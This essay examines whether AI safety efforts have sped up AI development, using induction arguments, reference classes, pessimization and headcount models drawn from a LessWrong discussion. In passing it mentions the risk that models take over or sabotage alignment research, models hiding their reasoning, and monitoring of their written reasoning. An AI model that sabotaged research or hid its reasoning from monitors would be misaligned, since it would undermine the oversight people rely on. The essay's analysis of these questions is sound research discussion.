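*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text after *pretraining*, its first stage of training. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress that developers could use to agree on limits.

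*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra and Denain (2026), found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times as fast.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. In late 2025, a supporter of the overhang argument could have taken this as good evidence that GPT-4 had used up the easy gains from larger models. Pretraining then sped up just as AI was beginning to do a good part of the research. If early scaling did cause a slowdown, the slowdown at OpenAI ended too soon to be much use.

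Progress continued by other routes during the pause in pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability test. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. When easy gains run short in one part of AI development, researchers can move to another part where gains are still easy.

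A reader might instead see the burst as the release of an overhang. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its research continued and its chip supply grew. Once OpenAI solved its problems, in gw's account, it applied two years of research at once and then trained a series of larger models on chips it already had. Greg Brockman described the model released around then as two years of research coming to fruition together.

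If gw is right, this is evidence that unused methods and chips can produce a sudden rush of progress, and steadier scaling in 2024 and 2025 would probably have made 2026 less abrupt. It would also have given OpenAI better models sooner. The overhang came from a technical failure at a company that was trying to go fast, so we can't tell from this case whether deliberately speeding up would have left more time near a dangerous level of capability.

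The faster fall in loss may be misleading. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden change is an artefact of the method. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has noted no matching break in two broader indices of ability. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers. If so, the fall in loss exaggerates how much faster AI as a whole is improving.

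It also isn't clear that using AI to develop AI caused the recent acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), compared the companies in November 2026 and found that each had roughly doubled its pace once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's change, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

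Both changes would then look like the start of a methods overhang, when a neglected method is put to use. But such an overhang should also run out, and nostalgebraist describes OpenAI's faster pace as roughly constant since 2024. If METR's guess about Anthropic is right instead, faster progress is already speeding up further progress, and *c* may be negative for the work that led to the initial speedup.

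## What past cases can and cannot show about the next one

If past efforts to make AI safe mostly sped up its development, it is natural to expect the next effort to do the same. Ngo reasons partly this way. He says four things that people worried about AI are doing now seem likely to repeat old mistakes. Two of the four are pressing the US government to take AGI much more seriously and trying to build automated alignment researchers.

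Written out, the argument is:

1. Past safety efforts sped AI up.
2. The next safety effort is of the same kind.
3. So the next safety effort will probably speed AI up.

The argument goes directly from particular past cases to the next one. *The Problem of Induction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls a general law between the two a "dispensable middle step". Someone can therefore accept the conclusion about the next case without believing that safety work always speeds AI up, and one project that slowed AI down wouldn't refute that conclusion.

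An argument from past cases is a *crude induction* if it predicts the next case from past outcomes without a model of what produced them. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the term more narrowly in *A Neglected Argument* (1908), to mean concluding that something never happens because nobody has a well-established example of it. Peirce thought this the weakest kind of argument, since one good example can refute it. For example, scientists once believed that stones never fall from the sky, and had to give up that belief towards the end of the eighteenth century.

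An early draft of *A Neglected Argument* adds a dilemma that also applies to the wider sense of the term. A vague conclusion is of little use, but a single contrary case can disprove a definite one. For example, "Safety work tends to backfire" is compatible with almost any result, whereas one alignment paper that nobody reads is enough to disprove "Safety work always speeds AI up."

Peirce contrasted crude induction with *gradual induction*, which revises an estimate with each new case. The "probably" in the argument's conclusion requires such an estimate, so the number of cases matters.

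### Five cases that overlap

Suppose we count five past efforts: the founding of DeepMind, the founding of OpenAI, the scaling up of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the research on human feedback, and the founding of Anthropic. Suppose also that all five sped AI up. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for predicting the next case. If something happened in *s* out of *n* cases, the chance that it happens next time is

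(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

For five successes in five cases, the rule gives 6/7, or about 0.86. It assumes that every possible success rate was equally likely before we saw any cases, and that the cases are independent, like separate tosses of the same biased coin.

The five efforts were far from independent. Amodei had a part in three of them. He ran the OpenAI team that worked on human feedback, led the scaling work and then co-founded Anthropic. Tallinn invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's founders were reacting to Google's purchase of DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders had just built GPT-3. If DeepMind had failed in 2011, several of the later cases might have turned out differently or never happened.

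Statisticians have a formula for how many independent cases a set of overlapping ones is worth. If every pair of cases has the same correlation ρ, the effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Five cases with a correlation of 0.75 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.75), or 1.25, independent cases. Replacing both fives in Laplace's rule with 1.25 gives 2.25 / 3.25, or about 0.69. This correction is rough because the first formula is meant for averages of correlated measurements. The 0.75 is also only an illustration, since nobody has measured how closely these cases are linked.

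| Correlation between cases | What five cases are worth | Chance that the next effort speeds AI up, after five cases | The same, after ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

At a correlation of 0.75, going from five cases to ten raises the chance by less than one percentage point. Even a thousand such cases would provide only as much evidence as 1.33 independent ones. Adding Irving's move to DeepMind or the work on WebGPT to the list therefore strengthens the argument only slightly, and less than one case from an unconnected group would, because all of these cases involve the same few people and ideas.

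With so little evidence, the starting estimate also matters a lot. Laplace's rule starts at 50%. Someone who started at 20%, and was just as ready to revise that estimate, would put the chance that the next project speeds AI up at 77% after five independent cases, but only 51% after the five correlated ones. Two people could therefore accept the same history and disagree about whether the next project is more likely than not to speed AI up.

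None of these figures measures the size of the effect. Suppose a new project has a 69% chance of bringing AGI forward by one day and a 31% chance of delaying it by a week. The project will probably speed AI up, but on average it delays AGI by about a day and a half. Estimates for past cases also vary enormously, from the few days Christiano guessed for his own work to the four years one commenter gave as an upper limit for the whole safety community. That limit is for the whole group, so dividing it by the number of people wouldn't give the effect of adding one more.

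### Which efforts people remember

The five efforts are on the list because they are famous, and they are famous largely because they led to companies and products. Selecting cases this way can make speed-ups look much more common than they are. Suppose 20 of 100 safety efforts sped AI up noticeably. If historians heard about 18 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 80, they would find speed-ups in 18 of 22 cases and estimate the rate at 82% instead of 20%.

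Some of the missing cases are decisions to hold back. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, chose to keep its research private by default because it worried about helping others build stronger AI. That decision is on record because MIRI announced it, but a person who turns down a job usually has nothing to announce. A commenter under *What just happened?* pointed out that outsiders mostly can't tell someone who decided not to join a leading developer from someone who couldn't have been hired.

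Even the well-known examples of restraint tend to involve people who first joined a developer. Jan Kulveit, from the Prague group that kept quiet about its ideas in 2023, cited Daniel Kokotajlo, who became known for warning about the risks after leaving OpenAI. Kulveit argued that a more far-sighted Kokotajlo would never have joined, and that hardly anyone would then have noticed him or held him up as an example of integrity.

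Another commenter searched YouTube for Ngo, who worked at two leading developers, and found many talks and interviews. Searching for Scott Garrabrant, a theorist who had kept his distance from those developers, the commenter found only a couple of presentations. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher whom the commenter also failed to find, thought the difference was largely a matter of taste and said that he turns down many invitations. Working at a developer helps make people visible, though other factors matter too.

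The people in the famous cases may be unusual as well. One commenter argued that competitive fields promote those who seek power, so the best-known people in AI safety could mostly be power-seekers even if the rest of the field isn't. In that case, the five efforts would be much weaker evidence about someone starting a first research job than about people who rise to run companies.

One participant in the discussion suggested recording harm more carefully instead of trying to credit restraint, much as a government taxes pollution. This would be easier because harmful work leaves evidence, and it might improve incentives. But it would make the record even more lopsided as a basis for prediction, because it would add careful accounts of work that sped up AI development and still omit work that people quietly refused to do.

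Some of the cases missing from the record would count against safety work. A warning about AGI might have inspired an engineer to try to build it, and this, like a decision to hold back, would rarely leave a trace. More cases of restraint than of acceleration are probably missing, because a person who speeds AI up a lot usually produces something visible, but nobody has counted.

### What kind of effort is the next one?

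The second premise says the next effort is of the same kind as the earlier ones. Every project belongs to many kinds at once. Suppose a researcher joins a leading developer this month to study whether its models hide their reasoning. What the past suggests about this project depends on how we classify it:

| If we class the project as | The record includes |
|---|---|
| Work by safety-motivated people at leading developers | GPT-3, ChatGPT and Claude |
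| Research that makes models do what their users want | RLHF, which made products better |
| Research on what happens inside models | No clear speed-up in Ngo's history |
| Testing that can hold back a release | The GPT-6.1 model that OpenAI shelved |

The probability we give an event can change with the class we put it in, and the event alone doesn't determine which class to use. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. It is best known as an objection to the view that probabilities are frequencies. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek argues that versions of it also arise for other leading views of probability, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. Someone who relies on a hunch that a piece of safety work will backfire, instead of counting cases, therefore still has to decide which past cases should inform the hunch.

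Large amounts of data help with only some versions of the reference class problem. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* finds that when people make many predictions at once, statistical methods can efficiently reduce the problem across the whole set. Those methods can't settle the right probability for one individual case. A funder with records of a thousand projects could use them to improve its forecasts overall, but they wouldn't help someone weighing one job offer with only five famous efforts to go on.

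"Safety effort" is a particularly loose class because its meaning has drifted. In the comments under *What just happened?*, Ngo sorts the work into three types: work that tackles the hard parts of alignment directly, work that aims to produce more of the first type, and work that aims to produce more of the second. In what he calls a very stylised retelling, the field began with theory, then Christiano presented RLHF as work of the second type, and Amodei presented scaling as work of the third. By then, building GPT-3 could count as alignment work. The effects of building GPT-3 are poor evidence about the effects of theoretical research, even though the same label covers both.

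Ngo had a version of this argument with Sam Marks, the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, about Marks's job. Ngo had compared AI development to the build-up to the First World War, in which people in many of the war machine's most crucial positions said they were there for safety. Marks thought the comparison applied mainly to people who want their own side to win, and that others might be more like battlefield medics. He also offered a more awkward comparison, to engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this will also help their army fight. Ngo thought the engineers were the closer match, and imagined a group that sets out to prevent a great war, inspires several countries to open new weapons laboratories, and goes to work in them on more accurate weapons.

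The choice between medics and engineers matters for pace because engineers improve the weapons directly, while medics may have little effect on how fast the weapons improve. Marks's description of his recent work partly supports Ngo's choice. He says he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of the work makes models more commercially valuable, and to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who care more about the commercial race.

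### When a cause carries over

Even with the right class, a cause that had an effect in one place may not have it in another. The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright (2011) studies this problem in medicine and public policy, where people often have good evidence that a treatment worked somewhere and want to know whether it will work for them. She says that answering this by counting successes requires a large and varied set of cases, a reason to think the result carries over at all, and an account of how far it does.

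Some facts carry over easily from one case to others, so one good experiment on the charge of an electron is enough to establish the charge of all electrons. The colour of birds carries over only sometimes, and a black swan may follow a hundred white ones. Cartwright calls causes "dicey" because many of them work only in combination with other factors.

She and Jeremy Hardie use an older analysis by the philosopher J. L. Mackie to explain why. *Causal inference and random trials* (2013) describes a cause in this sense as a necessary part of some combination of factors that is sufficient for the effect. The cause isn't sufficient alone, and other combinations could also produce the effect. For example, a dropped match starts a fire only if there is dry grass and oxygen, and lightning could have started the fire instead.

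GPT-3 came about partly because Amodei wanted a model strong enough to discuss human values, but it also depended on the transformer, Microsoft's ten thousand chips and Altman's ambition. Without the chips, Amodei's wish would have led to another small model and perhaps a paper. To predict that a similar wish will speed up AI today, we need to know whether it would again supply something developers lack. Few people at OpenAI were pushing for scale in 2019, but every leading developer now has many who are.

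*When randomization is not enough* applies Cartwright's ideas to trials of beta-blockers, drugs that ease the load on the heart. The drugs have a stable effect on the body, but the benefit to patients varies from trial to trial, depending on the patients and the care they receive. RLHF may be similar. It reliably makes a language model better at following instructions, but it could bring a product's release forward by months only if the developer had a strong model that was hard to use and no other good way to make it usable.

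If RLHF's effect depended on the conditions of 2022, we can't assume that the next alignment method will have a similar effect. It might still have some effect, though, by removing a different obstacle. Ngo suspects that grading work that is too difficult for people to check could be the next big obstacle to making AI more capable. If he is right, research on that problem could matter as much as RLHF did, or more.

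### Judging a policy instead of a project

The inductive argument is much stronger if it is about how people choose projects. A company, a training method and a chatbot have little in common, but the same way of reasoning could have led people to create all three.

Marks states this version of the argument himself in the comments under *What just happened?*: he follows a policy much like that of Christiano and Leike, their policy made things worse, and therefore he should change his. He readily accepts the first step. As he read about Christiano's choices, he kept thinking that he would have made them too. He also accepts that he should drop a policy that had bad results, and says he won't argue that "this time will be different". He disputes only that the results were bad overall.

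People usually reject an inductive argument by saying that this time is different, and they can always find some difference to point to. The people who built GPT-3, WebGPT and Claude all had detailed reasons for thinking that their own project would do more good than harm. If five such people each estimated a 10% chance of seriously speeding up AI, and four of them did, a sixth person's estimate of 10% wouldn't deserve much trust, however good their reasons sounded.

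A policy can also have bad results through bad luck. If a policy has a 30% chance of backfiring in each case, the chance of three backfires in a row is 2.7% if the cases are independent. But if all three depend on one shared mistake, such as underestimating how much investors would pay for larger models, the chance is 30%. The overlap between the famous cases therefore makes them weaker evidence about policies as well.

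Ngo has moved slightly towards the bad-luck explanation for RLHF. A commenter told him that Yudkowsky, one of the field's most pessimistic thinkers, had liked OpenAI's work on it at the time. Another commenter corrected this, saying that Yudkowsky had praised a follow-up paper on summarising text, particularly its measurements of what goes wrong when a model is trained too heavily to score well on its reward model. Ngo said that this might still move him a little, from thinking that the work had gone predictably badly to thinking that it was a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

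Marks's second step is easier to defend than he suggests if the claim is only about pace. He doubts that the earlier work made things worse overall, but he accepts that alignment progress speeds up commercial use by fixing faults that users notice. That gives a reason to expect the same effect again, so the induction is no longer crude. It supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that work on the visible faults of commercial models will speed AI up somewhat. We can't infer from it whether the speedup would be a day or a year, and we can infer little about research that doesn't affect products.

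### Motivated reasoning

Track records are also useful because people can easily fit detailed causal stories to the conclusion they want. Ngo argues that anyone can find a reason why their favourite research helps, since there are so many ways the future could go, or the past could have gone without them. Someone who wants a well-paid job at a famous company can focus on the scenarios in which taking it does good. Those scenarios may all be possible, and the person may be sincere.

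Kulveit argues that when people make the world more dangerous for money, it is usually because their beliefs have shifted until the rewarding choice looks harmless or even helpful. They rarely decide to do it knowingly. Kulveit adds that intelligence doesn't protect against this shift, because intelligent people come up with cleverer justifications.

While writing *What just happened?*, Ngo went back to an old post on whether the alignment community should be more willing to criticise AI companies, and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. This is one person's reading of one vote, but it is better evidence than a general theory about incentives, since the vote was on record and counts against him.

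A record of outcomes is harder to distort than a story, because people with a new plan can't change what happened before it. But someone still chooses which outcomes to count, and that person can have motives too. One commenter observed that Ngo's criticisms of the field had won him plenty of approval and status, so he might also be following incentives. Applying the same test to critics means asking them how they chose their cases.

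#### Pessimization

Ngo calls achieving the opposite of one's goal *pessimization* and divides it into three types. It is direct when an enemy sets out to harm your interests, and indirect when your own work helps people with other aims bring about what you feared. It is perverse when a group works against something it claims to want, for example because success would leave the group without a purpose.

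Technology for deflecting asteroids could indirectly cause the kind of disaster it is meant to prevent. Dangerous asteroids hit the Earth so rarely that, once the technology exists, the most likely cause of an impact may be someone misusing it to aim an asteroid at us. Ngo thinks early warnings about AGI worked in a similar way. People learned from them how powerful AI could be, but not much about what they could do to reduce the danger, and some of those people founded AI companies.

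*“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* argues that simpler explanations fit the same facts. Activists go where the problems are, so they are often present when things get worse, even if things would have gone just as badly without them. They also make mistakes, which do more damage where they have opponents. And opportunists exploit popular causes, as some businesspeople did when they raised money in the name of AI safety. The explanations lead to different expectations for the next project, because a group can correct its mistakes and keep opportunists out, but a group that is secretly afraid of success will keep failing.

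The same post objects that Ngo compares real groups with an imaginary one that makes no mistakes, rather than with whoever would have taken their place. For AI safety, the post suggests, those people would have been optimistic futurists who hardly noticed the risks. This is a good point about whether the safety community did well overall, but it doesn't settle how the community affected the pace of AI development. Optimists might have pushed AI development harder, or they might have failed to convince any investors.

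In reply, Ngo agreed that the concept could become a way to demoralise people, and that no one should use it directly to decide what to do. He hopes to describe the mechanisms more formally, and said that failing to should count significantly against the idea. Another commenter thought movements that backfire have usually just been unlucky and made one or two big mistakes. If that is true of AI safety, the famous cases all result from those one or two mistakes, and counting them separately gives too much weight to bad luck.

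#### Honest disagreement

Other critics accept that safety-motivated people sped AI up but doubt that self-deception explains it. One commenter under *What just happened?* attributed the speed-up to two honest disagreements. Some people expect AI itself to do most of the alignment work, perhaps 90%, so they see more capable AI as partly a way to solve the problem. Others care more about making the future very good if humanity survives than about raising the chance that it does. Either view makes faster progress look less harmful, even to someone who is not biased.

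This explanation strengthens the prediction about pace. If people speed AI up because they honestly think the benefits outweigh the costs, they will probably do it again when they get the chance. People who were deceiving themselves might notice and correct it, as Ngo believes he did. A person's stated view of the trade-off may therefore predict what they do next better than a theory of their hidden motives.

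The disagreement matters more for judging whether the past efforts failed. A commenter named Lukas pointed out that the people Ngo criticises mostly thought of speeding AI up as a downside that other benefits could outweigh. To show that they were wrong by their own standards, Ngo would have to weigh that downside against the benefits, not just show that it occurred.

Marks thinks past alignment work contributed to three benefits, partly by making language models the main route to AGI. Today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, which he attributes to their restraint. They write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also of some use on tasks where a computer can't check the answer, including safety research.

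Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but he attributes most of them to luck and is wary of concluding that the strategy was good. He should be equally wary of concluding from the things that went worse that the strategy was bad, because outcomes alone don't show how much it contributed.

Another commenter, Tom, made a narrower charge. Some people had said they would advance alignment faster than capabilities, but then mostly advanced capabilities, and later argued that it was worth it because it put careful people in charge. Tom thought they should lose some credibility for this, whatever the overall result. One reply was that a group only "pessimizes" a goal if it sets the goal back compared with doing nothing. For instance, effective altruists would have done more for animals if none of them had worked on the long-term future, but nobody would say they had made animals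 worse off.

Tom conceded that the safety community as a whole probably hadn't made alignment worse in that sense. He still thought it might have done worse than it would have by following obvious alternatives, such as refusing to do capabilities work. Both comparisons are reasonable. To judge whether the community helped, we should compare what it did with doing nothing, but the alternatives matter more to someone choosing what to do next.

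### What would make the argument better

An inductive argument about the next project should start with the mechanism by which the project would change the pace of AI development. For example, a new method might stop a model from ignoring instructions, customers might then pay more for the model, and the developer might spend the extra money on chips. Readers can check each of these steps and see what else they depend on, which they can't do if the argument is only that safety work sped AI up before. If the developer can already raise all the money it can spend, the last step fails and the method may have little effect on pace.

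A study of past cases also needs a comparison group, chosen without regard to how the cases turned out. A historian could take every grant that one funder made for AI safety in 2017, instead of starting from famous companies and working backwards. The list would include Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI, along with many grants that few people remember. For research careers, a training programme could follow the applicants it narrowly accepted and those it narrowly rejected. If many more of the accepted group were doing capabilities work five years later, that would be fairly good evidence that the programme moves people into such work, but it wouldn't show how much those people changed the pace of AI development.

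Researchers have compared many cases in one small area, safety benchmarks, which are the standard tests of progress on safety. A commenter under *What just happened?* helped check how closely scores on these benchmarks follow models' general capabilities. The link was strong for about half of them, so a developer could improve its scores on those just by building a more capable model. This gives people a way to sort projects before they start, without relying on anyone's account of their own motives, though it doesn't show that work on those benchmarks speeds up AI development.

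Finally, people can write down their predictions in advance, and even a wrong prediction can be informative. Leike said in 2019 that AGI might be about six years away. By Ngo's account, he was wrong about the date but right that progress would be faster than almost anyone thought. We can judge the two claims separately because he told colleagues at the time what he expected.

Ngo predicts that automating alignment research will speed up AI more than its supporters think, because of the overlap in skills. To test this, Ngo and the supporters would each have to say how large a speed-up they expect. Ngo gives no figure in *What just happened?*, and without both figures, almost any speed-up could later count as more than the supporters expected.

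## The effect of additional safety work today

Someone who starts in AI safety now joins a much larger field than the one that produced DeepMind and OpenAI. In a 2026 exchange on Nikola Jurkovic's LessWrong page, one participant argued that newcomers therefore speed AI up much less than early arrivals did. When Yudkowsky wrote about AGI in 2008, few people took the idea seriously, so he supplied a large share of the discussion, and his readers included an unusual number of people with the talent to build it. Most machine learning researchers weren't thinking about AGI, so people motivated by safety helped found the companies that were. Many researchers at those companies now expect AGI, so the participant expected that persuading one more friend to work on safety would speed AI up much less.

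### One more among 40, or among 10,000

Suppose 40 people are trying to build AGI, and progress is proportional to their number. One more raises the pace by 2.5%, so after a year the field is about nine days ahead of where it would have been. If 10,000 people are trying, one more raises the pace by 0.01%, and after a year the field is 53 minutes ahead. Both headcounts are invented. Real progress probably grows more slowly than headcount, which would make both effects smaller. AI systems that do research further reduce a newcomer's share of the work, unless the newcomer directs many of them.

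Ngo replied that OpenAI and Anthropic account for a huge proportion of the last decade's progress, and that safety researchers were closely involved with both. He thinks helping to create those companies should count as capabilities work, in which case the safety community did a very significant fraction of all such work. The other participant could accept this, because a small group can have a large effect when nobody else is trying.

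Ngo goes further in his second reply, where he distinguishes people who try to think for themselves about advanced AI from people who talk about AGI because it has become respectable. He argues that the independent thinkers still drive a lot of acceleration by working out what comes next, and often by then building it. His example is AI that improves itself, which he says most researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI don't take seriously. He says people at Anthropic tend to, and that this helped Anthropic catch up from far behind.

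If he is right, the average share is a poor guide to one person's effect. Suppose ten of the 10,000 people produce half of all progress. Each of the ten then accounts for 5% of progress, or 18 days a year, and each of the others accounts for 26 minutes. An average newcomer has a one in 1,000 chance of joining the ten, so the expected effect is still 53 minutes. For a newcomer who is five times as likely to join them, it is about 2.6 hours. A newcomer would need roughly an even chance of joining the ten to match the nine days of the smaller field.

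Ngo's reply therefore matters a great deal for someone who may found a company or set its research direction, but much less for a typical trainee. His example is also already out of date. Whatever the average researcher at OpenAI believes, the company has announced a target date for an automated AI researcher, so it no longer needs a safety researcher to suggest the idea. Independent thinkers could still come up with a later step that the companies haven't thought of, but nobody can say in advance what it would be.

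### The ratio argument

A safety researcher can accept that their work somewhat affects the pace of AI development and still argue that it affects safety more. In *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer session, Christiano argued that even if he tried full-time to push AI forward, he would be "a small part of that effort". He said that he wasn't trying to do this, and that he made up a much larger fraction of the work that people would regret losing if AI went faster.

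Suppose *C* people work on capabilities and *S* on safety. Let *k* be the capabilities progress that one safety researcher produces as a by-product, measured against an average capabilities worker. One more safety researcher raises the pace by a fraction *k*/*C*, which shortens the time that all the others have before AGI. For each year of safety work the newcomer adds, the rest of the field loses

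*kS* / *C* years.

If 10,000 people work on capabilities, 500 work on safety and *k* is 0.2, the loss is 1% of the gain. If AGI is five years away, the newcomer brings it forward by 53 minutes, so the 500 colleagues lose about 18 days of work in total, while the newcomer adds five years. Even if all 500 have the same spillover, their combined effect is to bring AGI forward by only 18 days.

The gain disappears if *k* reaches *C*/*S*, which is 20 in this example. In a hypothetical small field with 40 people on capabilities and 20 on safety, *k* would only have to reach 2. The argument holds if a safety researcher contributes less to capabilities than an ordinary engineer does, but it could fail if a few safety researchers contribute as much as dozens of engineers.

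A 2021 reply to Christiano, apparently by Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, made that point. She argued that if safety-minded people are broadly right about AI, they are right about some important things that the rest of machine learning gets wrong, so they might contribute as much as a much larger fraction of the field. She added that Christiano sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to other researchers. This also bears on replacement, because other researchers won't soon do work that depends on ideas they haven't noticed.

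The participant in the 2026 exchange read this as a prediction that the safety researchers of 2021 would speed AI up quite a bit, and thought it had aged well. Christiano had said only that they might be able to. But when asked in the same session which work he was proudest of, he named making RLHF more practical and getting people at OpenAI excited about it as one of two candidates. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months after that session.

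Christiano had considered this danger when a reader asked him to imagine that, a hundred years on, his research had clearly turned out to be bad for the world, and to explain what had happened. He gave five possibilities in roughly descending order of plausibility. The last was that alignment had hastened the arrival of dangerous AI, either because nobody could build very useful systems without it or because it promised developers a profit. He listed this after crowding out better researchers, persuading people of false conclusions, giving irresponsible projects social cover, and making people worry less about alignment.

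He also thought people in his circles tended to overestimate the harm their work might do by accident, because changing the world a lot usually takes a lot of effort. That seems right about most research, but it is less reassuring about research inside a company that is looking for a product, where other people will supply the effort. One LessWrong commenter estimates that, weighted by talent, more than half of the people in AI safety now work at the leading developers, where product teams can easily pick up a useful idea.

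The argument also depends on the safety work being helpful. If it isn't, there is no benefit to offset even a tiny effect on pace. Christiano accepted this, but said he would then have more important reasons to stop doing it.

### What different kinds of work do to the pace

The by-product *k* must vary a good deal between projects, and so must the chance that somebody else would do the same work.

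| Kind of work | How it could change the pace | Who might do it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment that improves products | Removes faults that put customers off | The developer's other engineers |
| Evaluations and forecasts | Give developers a score to beat and investors a trend to bet on, but can also hold up a release | Developers and commercial testing firms |
| Interpretability (research on what happens inside models) | Might show engineers how to build better models | Developers whose customers want explanations |
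| Automated alignment research | Trains skills that AI also needs for capabilities research | Developers, which want automated researchers anyway |
| Outside assessment | Can delay a release, or reassure buyers and regulators | Developers' own testers, or auditors required by law |
| Policy | Restricts or helps every developer in a jurisdiction | Company lobbyists, if the policy helps companies |

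Safety researchers are easiest to replace when they work on products. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, pointed out that a company can often give this work to staff who have no safety motive. Suppose a safety researcher would fix a fault in six months, and an engineer from another project would need eight. If the researcher refuses, the fix comes two months later and the other project loses eight months of work. The company is in effect one employee short, so the effect on its pace depends on how good an employee the researcher was and how soon it can hire another.

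*Evaluations and forecasts.* Ngo thinks Barnes now underestimates how much METR contributes to acceleration. He gave no figure in the exchange and didn't say how the acceleration happens. One plausible route is METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, which shows progress as a single rising line that investors can extrapolate. But commercial firms such as Artificial Analysis rank models too, and developers can't make progress without measuring it. Without METR, investors would probably have relied on another measure and invested anyway.

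Evaluation groups also train people who may leave. In 2025 three former employees of Epoch AI founded Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise. The company aims to fully automate labour as soon as possible. A critic on the EA Forum presumed that it would build on tests its founders had developed at Epoch. The effect on pace depends on how soon another company would have sold developers equally good simulations. But tests can also stop a release, as OpenAI's did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

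The EA Forum post *a rocket interpretability analogy* raises the question of how keen interpretability researchers would be if they thought of themselves as making tools for developers to turn into better products. A LessWrong commenter who defends the field doubts that it has produced many useful capabilities insights so far, and gives two examples of important insights that came from elsewhere. The transformer came from thinking about how to keep many chips busy at once, and a 2022 correction to the scaling laws came from noticing a mistake in how much text developers were using. The commenter compares trying to improve a network by understanding every part of it to trying to run an economy by befriending random citizens, which would teach you something but be less useful than studying interest rates.

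Others in that discussion worried that published results give capabilities researchers ideas faster. The defender agreed this might happen once interpretability starts to work, but thought it would still be a much less efficient way to improve AI than working on that directly. For now, the effect on the pace of AI development looks small.

Work on automating alignment research could have a large effect on the pace of AI development. Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that if people had been trying to automate alignment research a few years ago, they could easily have invented reasoning models along the way. Sam Marks of Anthropic favours a plan in which each generation of AI helps people make the next one safe. This requires models that don't take over or sabotage the research and are good enough at it to be useful. Much of the research consists of tasks that no computer can score, such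 as investigating an incident and writing an accurate report.

Developers would train models on tasks with a clear score without any help from the safety community. Marks thinks AI has so far done much less to speed up work on tasks without one. A safety researcher who finds a way to train models on those tasks would therefore supply something scarce, and a company could immediately use it for commercial research. Others are less likely to do this work in the researcher's place than to fix how a chatbot talks to users, although every leading developer has reason to look for the same method.

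*Outside assessment.* A developer's own staff can repeat an assessor's tests but can't provide an independent opinion. An unfavorable independent opinion may delay a release, while a favorable one may persuade a cautious bank or government to buy sooner. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should make individual assessors easier to replace, since developers will have to hire someone.

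*Policy.* Companies will lobby for visas, power stations and chip factories whether or not safety-motivated people join in. Few people get paid to ask for restrictions. If California ordered a pause, developers might move their headquarters and staff to another state, but Jurkovic thinks the move would be costly enough to slow them down substantially anyway. A campaigner who raised the chance of a one-year pause by one in 10,000 would delay AI by an expected 53 minutes, enough to offset the speedup from a year's work by the average member of the hypothetical field of 10,000. The true figure for any particular campaigner may be higher or lower than one in 10,000, and the calculation assumes that a one-year pause would delay AI by a full year.

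### Solving problems that companies would solve anyway

If developers would fix a problem for commercial reasons, fixing it for them may save no time. *the ai people have been right a lot*, a discussion on the EA Forum, includes the argument that companies would have done much of the safety work without an AI safety movement, because customers don't want a black box. On this view, the situation would have turned out much the same if the movement had stayed out of AI, so safety researchers did not speed AI up much, but they also achieved little.

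One critic inside the field wrote on the EA Forum that a lot of outside safety research has drifted into work that a company's own safety team would do, such as testing and monitoring models. The critic thought this work was good for society but questioned whether donors should fund it as though it reduced the risk of extinction. Another commenter thought safety teams at most developers mainly exist to reassure the public and make models obedient enough to sell. A third called this very false of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and fairly false of OpenAI. This commenter said a lot depends on whether a team looks for useful work the company won't resist or just follows its incentives.

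Suppose a developer can't release a model until it fixes fault X, which customers can see. Its engineers would fix X in six months. Nobody there is working on fault Y, which customers can't see and which will take the safety team 24 months to fix. If the safety team first fixes X in three months, the model comes out three months earlier and work on Y starts three months later.

Working on X may still be worthwhile if the team learns something from it. Marks defends studying today's faults as analogies for later ones, and says that researchers who skip the simple steps almost always regret it. In the example, the team breaks even only if the work on X cuts the time needed for Y by six months, three to make up for the late start and three for the early release.

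Going straight to Y doesn't entirely avoid the problem either. Marks thinks better methods for the deep problems would very likely also make current models behave better, and so sell better. Irving, who led DeepMind's work on Sparrow, took a similar view when explaining his move to a government institute. He wrote that technical safety work at developers "both improves safety and speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI", as quoted in *What just happened?*. He thought the benefits outweighed the downsides in many cases, but found the arguments uncomfortable to live with day to day.

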